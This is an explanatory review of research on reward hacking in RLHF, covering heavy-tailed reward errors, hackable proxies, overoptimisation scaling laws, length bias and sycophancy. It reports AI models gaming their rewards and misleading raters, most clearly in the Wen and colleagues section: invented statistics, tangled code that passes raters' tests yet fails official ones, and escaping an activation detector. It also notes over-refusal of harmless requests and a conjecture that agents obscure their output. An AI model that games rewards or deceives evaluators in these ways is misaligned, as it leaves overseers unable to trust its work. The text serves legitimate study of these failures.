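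*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty in RLHF, which is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward, can fail completely when those errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail. A new policy behaves the same way, except that one in 10,000 of its answers is chosen to score above a million. This raises its average score by about 100 or more, since a ten-thousandth of a million is 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, because the policy rarely gives such answers and the starting model is far more likely to produce them than it would be if its scores were normally distributed. The other 9,999 answers are no better than before. If the scores had followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50 million.

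The theorem generalises this to any heavy-tailed distribution of scores. For any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't move far within a small KL limit. So some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but have almost the same quality as the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true quality without limit.

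The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that reward and KL divergence may well increase together, possibly along with quality. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence fixed. A policy that already has a very high reward can then raise it further by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it loses little reward if the quality of its other answers falls.

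Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards have heavy tails, using two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model, but its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas the theorem describes large gains in reward with little divergence. The search found no sign of a heavy tail, but it covered too small a fraction of possible strings to rule one out.

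Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which light-tailed, independent error should not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent of quality, since the features that push a reward model's score too high may also make an answer worse. They also show that a proxy can be unbiased at every level of quality and still fail. If only mediocre answers have noisy scores, for example, the highest scores go to mediocre answers that were overrated by chance.

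In the rare-exploit example, error depends on quality in the same way. The score is bounded, but large errors occur only in low-quality answers. RLHF would do worse here than best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while RLHF weights answers by exp(r/β), which also depends on the size of the score. With β at 1, exploits would make up over 99% of answers after ideal training. For any β of 0.1 or more, mean quality would be at most about 0.06, compared with 1.2 for the best of ten.

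Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. It also helps with the rare exploit. If the developers capped the proxy at 3 and kept β at 1, exploits would make up 11% of answers, and mean quality would be about 0.65. A cap can do harm, however, when the extreme values reflect real outcomes. Capped rewards would give a stock-trading system no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

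### Can any proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if switching to any available policy with a higher average proxy reward never lowers the average true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable because no plan with a higher score is worse for the owner, though plans with equal scores can differ in value. If it earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Leaving things out of the reward is harmless here only if everything omitted is together worth no more to the owner than any single thing included.

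That robot follows a fixed plan, but a language model draws its answers at random. Suppose it can write three summaries, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 0 to readers. A proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0, so it puts them in the right order. A policy that always writes B has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, even though readers are better off with the first.

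Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same is true for sets limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

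This result covers far more policies than training will ever visit, and Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about which ones it visits. They call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts low proxy scores for very good behaviour as disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would rank a solution to climate change below clean plates, but this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to find such a solution. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should ignore small disagreements or weight each one by how likely training is to reach it.

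Under their definition, both the noisy score and the score with rare exploits are hackable, although optimisation improves answers in the first case and ruins them in the second. The theorem rules out an imperfect proxy that is provably safe over all policies, but developers can't use it to tell which proxies are dangerous. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy with a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

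A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024), classifies both cases correctly. It starts from a base policy, such as the model before training, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs if the policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The rare-exploit score has a correlation of about 0.55 with quality on the starting model's answers, and full optimisation lowers quality from about 0 to −2, so the score is hackable, while the noisy score is not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The definition can also be too lenient. Between 13 and 80 draws in the table, quality falls as the proxy rises, but the definition doesn't yet count this as hacking because quality is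 still above its starting level.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Two proposed general explanations of reward hacking date from 2026. In the first, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, Wang and colleagues attribute hacking to three interacting processes.

The first process is compression. People judge an answer by many features, but an evaluator reduces them to a score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a verifier that checks only the result gives a correct guess the same score as a correct derivation. The second process is amplification. Training shifts probability towards high-scoring answers that are easy to produce, and Wang and colleagues argue that exploits are often easier to produce than real work. The third process is co-adaptation. Developers revise the evaluator as the policy changes and learns to game it, but the hypothesis holds that this often stabilises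 blind spots instead of removing them.

Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels by what the policy exploits. At the lowest level, it exploits surface features, such as length or agreement with the user. At the next, it exploits reasoning steps that the evaluator doesn't check, then weaknesses of the judge or reward model, and finally the surroundings, such as test files and logs. Wang and colleagues expect policies to move up these levels as models become more capable and optimisation becomes stronger.

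The survey supports the hypothesis by reinterpreting earlier experiments rather than running a new one designed to test it. The evidence supports some of the three proposed processes better than others.

Compression alone is not enough to cause hacking. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a single number can order answers perfectly. If the proxy equals true quality plus a constant, every score is wrong, but choosing the highest one never systematically lowers quality. The noisy score also discards information, yet optimising it raises quality. Since every practical evaluator compresses something, the hypothesis needs a way to tell harmful compression from harmless compression before training starts. Wang and colleagues' definition of compression, a general mapping from features to a score, doesn't provide one.

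The evidence for amplification is better. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents on long tasks, found that the gap between success on the proxy task and success on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an LLM judge's approval rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects didn't change. This is a single case, but it shows that selecting prompts by score can amplify an exploit without updating the model's weights.

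It is less clear how amplification works. Wang and colleagues emphasise that training pushes the policy into regions where the evaluator saw little data. Wahi replies that an evaluator can also make large mistakes close to the starting model. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the starting model of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand draws. In the rare-exploit table, that much divergence is enough to replace nearly every ordinary answer with an exploit, because one in a hundred of the starting model's answers was already an exploit.

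The two papers also describe the same earlier work differently. According to Wang and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Wahi reports that the same analysis allows four patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. The rare exploit and the noisy score already show that an imperfect proxy can produce more than one pattern.

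The prediction that more capable models hack more has mixed support. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in its coding environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models that, when questioned directly, also showed a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept.

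That finding fits the claim that capable models come to treat the evaluator as a target. It doesn't show that modelling the evaluator caused the hacking, since both might appear once a model is good enough at coding. Such modelling also can't be necessary for hacking in general, because the 2017 summariser raised its ROUGE score with broken sentences, and nothing suggests that it represented the scoring program.

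The claim that co-adaptation preserves blind spots has the weakest support. Wang and colleagues themselves cite work in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback over repeated rounds of RLHF slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the last. This suggests that revising the evaluator partly works. To test the claim directly, researchers could track particular blind spots through several rounds and count how many survive.

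### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

The second account comes from economics. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort from the tasks their employer can't measure well to the ones it can. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies their model to AI training.

An AI agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among N qualities of its output, and each improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The evaluator covers only K of them, fewer than N. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

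- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluator covers
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it doesn't cover

Here w is how much the designers care about the quality, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward, rather than the designers' real aims, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered quality and generally puts in less, so total value is below its maximum. They call this an equilibrium because, with the evaluator fixed, the agent can't do better on its weighted objective by dividing its effort differently.

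Suppose readers value clarity and accuracy equally, the evaluator scores only clarity, at its correct weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. Ideally, the agent would split its effort equally between the two. With λ at 0.5, it puts 80% of its effort into clarity, and total value is 5% below the ideal. With λ at 0.9, it puts 99% into clarity, and the loss is 23%. The theorem implies that some distortion is inevitable, but it may be small.

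The theorem also compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. If training doubles the agent's effort budget without changing the 80–20 split, accuracy improves too. The theorem therefore predicts that the agent will neglect unmeasured qualities, but not that true quality will fall as it does in the rare-exploit table.

Wang and Huang also predict which qualities will suffer. Their distortion index divides the agent's weight for a quality by the designers' weight. If a reward model overvalues users' satisfaction relative to factual accuracy, the index is higher for satisfaction, and the agent should become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. A reward that overvalues length should produce padding. Researchers already knew of both behaviours, so these predictions make the model plausible but do not test it. The index is useful because developers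 can estimate it before deployment by measuring how a reward model's score responds to each quality.

An index above 1 on a covered quality doesn't always mean that the quality gets too much effort, although they claim it does when qualities are equally responsive. Suppose three qualities are equally important, and the evaluator gives the first twice its proper weight, the second ten times and the third none. With λ at 0.5 and the same square-root returns, the first quality has an index of 1.5 but receives only about 7% of the effort, when it should ideally receive a third, because the second takes most of the budget. Effort depends on how the indices compare with one another, so the index is safer as a ranking among equally important qualities.

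Their most distinctive prediction is about agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair interacts, an agent with 4 tools has at least 10 such qualities and one with 20 tools has at least 210. An evaluator that covers two qualities per tool covers 80% of them for 4 tools and 19% for 20. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share covered falls towards zero as tools are added.

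A single check of the final result could, in principle, cover every interaction at once. Wang and Huang argue that it can't, because a single score gives feedback on only one dimension, however complex the evaluator is. This conflicts with their own model, in which the covered qualities already enter the agent's objective as one weighted sum. If that sum included all N qualities at their correct weights, the agent would divide its effort ideally. An end-to-end check may still miss many interactions, but that depends on which qualities affect its score and how strongly, not on its having one output.

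Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start putting effort into making their output harder to evaluate. Past that threshold, greater capability could leave the designers worse off. They offer a partial argument and say a full proof would need stronger assumptions than the rest of the paper uses.

Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, but they suggest testing the tool prediction directly by giving the same base model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluator doesn't cover. Those qualities should get worse as tools are added. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, has since implemented a version of the distortion index. This version measures how well a set of test cases covers each quality relative to the best-covered one, omits λ and the designers' weights, and adjusts for the number of tools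 with a formula that the library describes as a heuristic. The result is a forecast of which qualities are at risk. Testing it would require training policies on the same reward and measuring which qualities decline.

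## How far can a reward model be optimised before answers get worse?

In theory, answers can get worse even as a reward model scores them higher. Finding out when this happens in practice requires a gold score, the reference measure of answer quality, at many stages of optimisation and for many reward models. Collecting that many human judgements is very expensive, so in 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used a large reward model in place of people. Later studies have reused this design and tested whether the paper's curves relating gold score to optimisation hold in other settings.

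### A large reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues started with a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human choices for InstructGPT. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. They used a policy to generate pairs of answers to the same prompts, and in each pair they labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, which, like human choices, recorded only which answer was preferred. The researchers set aside 10,000 for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

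They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and had the gold model score the resulting answers. They used best-of-n sampling, with up to 60,000 draws per prompt, and the PPO algorithm with the KL penalty switched off. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average.

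The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tests combining several reward models as a remedy, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Making the gold model larger gives the proxies the same difficulty in capturing its preferences.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root makes sense if quality is normally distributed. With standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is then roughly σ√(2 log n) above average when n is large. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so even perfect selection gives a gain proportional to √KL.

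Their fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score. The coefficient α represents the early benefit of optimisation, and β represents how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β with a gold score of α²/4β. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve has slope α − β log d − β. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a gold score of β·e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The following coefficients are illustrative:

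| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.15 | 106 | 1.55 | 786 |

In the top row, the peak corresponds to about 1,400 draws per prompt. The reinforcement-learning curve is very sensitive to β because the ratio α/β appears in an exponent. Lowering β by a quarter moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106.

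Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with at most 1,000 draws (a KL of about 6), and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to 60,000 draws (a KL of about 10). The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but the alternatives they tried with a finite slope there either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They chose both formulas for their fit to the data rather than deriving them from a theory of how reward models fail.

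Neither curve gives a KL limit that is safe for every method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

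With reinforcement learning, a larger proxy reward model mainly delayed the decline in gold score and raised its peak, because α stayed almost the same for all proxy sizes while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The trend was regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

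Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL in these experiments, although InstructGPT's developers had used it to limit overoptimisation. It only made training settle at a lower KL, so stopping the unpenalised run early would have worked equally well. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

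Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the value of collecting new comparisons during training. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula adds βd log k to the final gold score. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, a single round that stops at the peak reaches 0.90, and four rounds over the same distance reach about 2.1. This assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances add up. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short, and they did not test it.

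### Later tests of the curves

Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. Its gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the one in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Even without a reward model, the policy can exploit regularities in a limited set of preferences.

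The irregular effect of data remained unexplained until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a formula for it. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can improve average quality by more than

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

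K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The term with K is the same √KL limit as before. The term with M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy can't do better than pick the best of those, since the comparisons contain no information about the rest.

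Developers should therefore raise the KL limit only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, the two terms are equal at a KL of about 13. With ten times as much data, developers would be justified in raising the limit by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of training data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%.

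For this proxy, the data don't show which of the top two curves fits better, though tests on the larger proxies favoured √(log M) when the labels had no noise. Under either curve, gains grow slowly as data is added. The trend also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

The bound levels off as K grows, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy can't lower average quality. The decline in the 2022 experiments must therefore have another cause, such as proxies that systematically overrate the selected answers. The 2026 experiments don't establish how that happens during reinforcement learning, because they only involved selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model. They also used no human preferences.

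### Can a model serve as the gold score?

The gold score in all these curves comes from a model with flaws of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge two resulting limitations. Reward models may make the same mistakes as each other, so results from the artificial setting may not carry over to people. The setting also measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model's labels and what people really want.

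One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring one was an explanation of how potholes let in water and damage vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, so it also scored a wrong answer above the right one. A single riddle is weak evidence about average scores, but it shows that a policy could exploit errors in both models at once.

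Shared mistakes of this kind would tend to hide overoptimisation, so quality as judged by people could peak earlier than the curves suggest. This objection barely weakens the basic finding, since the gold score fell even though the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels. But it is a good reason not to use a measured KL peak as a limit for a product trained on human choices.

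### Why benchmark accuracy predicts so little

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, because running a whole optimisation to test each one is slow. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality and could behave quite differently under overoptimisation.

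*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that scores on existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimised policies. The rare-exploit example showed how an accurate score can still lead to bad answers. Kim and colleagues ask which test designs best reflect the degree of overoptimisation and make three recommendations.

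The preferred and rejected answers in a test should differ as little as possible except in correctness. If all the correct solutions came from a textbook and all the wrong ones from a chatbot, a reward model could pass by recognising textbook style.

A test should also make several comparisons across a wide range of good and bad answers. Suppose a reward model ranks a correct solution above any one wrong solution 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it ranks the correct solution above all of nine wrong ones only 39% of the time. Best-of-n depends on the second figure, because one overrated answer can displace the correct one. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* presents RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with many wrong ones. Scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while scores on the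 widely used RewardBench correlated only weakly. The 2024 study also found that, for a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt was more effective than adding prompts.

Finally, the answers should come from many different models, because a reward model meets very varied text during training.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, rather than making close agreement with it the end goal. Benchmark designs that agreed extremely closely with measured overoptimisation were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. A reward model could also resist exploitation and still teach the policy little, for instance if it gave almost every answer the same score.

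### Longer answers

A falling gold score doesn't show what has gone wrong with the answers. The most familiar symptom is that they get longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer answers alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

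They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band can't come from a large change in length. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content entirely:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. As a simpler comparison, they had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models then compared the results with the starting model's answers.

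| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before and after ordinary RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, length reward without KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

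In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a reward that only counted tokens did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. They warn that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave an average length of 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty prevented the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to learn to write more descriptively. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful to readers.

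They traced most of the bias towards longer answers to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When they balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation. Adding good answers to other prompts as examples of bad answers worked better on WebGPT, halving the correlation and slightly raising accuracy.

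Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model outputs two numbers instead of one, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and its training combines three terms:

- The sum r_Q + r_L has to predict people's choices under the Bradley-Terry model.
- A second term, |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), pushes the length output towards a high correlation with length and the quality output towards none. Here ρ is the correlation.
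- A third term penalises overlap between the weights that produce the two outputs.

Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q alone and discards r_L.

ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01 on a set of human-rated conversations, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for long answers couldn't determine the result. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths. At every length, they preferred the policy trained with ODIN to one trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

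However, ODIN was still biased towards longer answers. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, ODIN agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, which is more than the ordinary reward model's 39.3% but still below chance. Together with its accuracy on the other pairs, this implies that ODIN favoured the longer answer in about 73% of test pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. A reward model can therefore favour longer answers within pairs even when its scores have almost no correlation with length over the whole test set.

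*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that length control has become common in evaluation too. But correcting for length does not generally prevent overoptimisation. In the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still declined with further optimisation, perhaps even more than without the correction. ODIN's designers must also identify the unwanted feature in advance, which later methods such as InfoRM are designed to avoid.

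A more general improvement to the reward model can shorten answers as a side effect. Hong, Lee and colleagues (*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, 2025) attribute overoptimisation mainly to excessive variation in the size of the reward model's internal vectors. With a more robust reward model, their policy's answers were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on a standard chatbot benchmark.

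### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can enter a reward model the same way length does. Suppose a user states a false belief and asks whether it is right. Four in ten raters know the facts and choose the answer that corrects the user, and the other six choose the one that agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable answer gets a reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

RLHF can turn this mild preference into a strong one. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the weight of the KL penalty, β, is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the agreeable answer about 60 times as often as the correction (e^(0.41/0.1)). A larger reward model or more comparisons from the same raters would not help, because the reward model already reproduces the raters' choices exactly.

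*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are sycophantic. In the 2023 work, a model trained to be helpful also became more sycophantic. But in the part with human subjects, the prompt explicitly told the model to deceive them, so that part didn't show that ordinary training makes models better at misleading people.

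### Wrong answers that convince raters

Wen and colleagues tested this directly on two tasks where they could check whether the answers were correct. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every unit test, 34 on average.

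They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the raters' later judgements at 0.59, almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.63).

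Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, and 10 students judged the programs. They had 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
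| Raters' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The last row covers only questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the errors can't easily explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

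The raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the cause.

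The errors had become harder to see. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one invented more convincing statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the original model's program failed at least one of the raters' tests despite passing 58.3% of the official ones.

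A detector that examined the model's internal activity didn't help either. It had almost perfectly identified the faulty programs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

This experiment covers the gap between what raters approve and what is true, which Gao and colleagues' design leaves out. A developer who used these raters' approval as the gold score would have seen steady improvement. The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit. At 250 words a minute, reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, so raters with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues did not test raters with more time or expertise.

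## Can a reward model be trained to ignore what people do not care about?

ODIN deals only with length. Other surface features, such as apologies or a cautious tone, may also correlate with raters' choices, and nobody has a complete list of them. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that doesn't need one. It limits how much information about an answer the reward model can keep, so that only the features most useful for predicting people's choices remain.

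### Reward misgeneralisation

Miao and colleagues attribute much of reward hacking to reward misgeneralisation, in which a reward model bases its scores on features that merely accompany preferred answers. Length is their main example, since people want detail but not length for its own sake. Another is excessive caution, since models trained on data with many harmful requests tend to refuse harmless ones too.

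More data of the same kind may not help. Miao and colleagues point out that a reward model can fit the same human feedback in several ways, even when there is plenty of it.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If two summaries are equally likely to win a comparison, the result has one bit of uncertainty. A signal that always predicts the winner shares one bit of information with the result, one that is right 90% of the time shares 0.53 bits, one that is right 75% of the time shares 0.19 bits, and a coin toss shares none.

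An information bottleneck is a short code placed between an input and a prediction. Training pushes the code to keep what helps the prediction and discard the rest of the input. In InfoRM, the input X is the pair of answers, the prediction Y is which one people preferred, and S is the latent code, a list of numbers that the reward model computes from the answers. The objective is to maximise

I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

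The first term measures how well the code predicts the preference. The second measures surplus information, meaning whatever the code contains about the answers beyond what the preference reveals. The weight β controls how strongly that surplus is penalized and is unrelated to the β in the RLHF objective.

Suppose the code can record which of two flood-wall summaries is more accurate, which is longer, or both. The more accurate summary wins 90% of comparisons. It is also the longer one 75% of the time, but length has no effect of its own on people's choices. With β at 0.1, the objective comes out as follows:

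| The code records | Bits about the preference | Surplus bits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Length only | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.53 | 1.28 | 0.40 |

The first and third codes predict preferences equally well, so ordinary reward-model training does not favour the first over the third, but the bottleneck favours accuracy alone.

Suppose instead that raters slightly prefer longer summaries, so the more accurate summary wins 95% of the time when it is also longer and 75% of the time when it is shorter, which still averages 90%. Recording length now adds 0.05 bits about the preference and 0.76 surplus bits. The best code therefore includes length only if β is below about 0.07.

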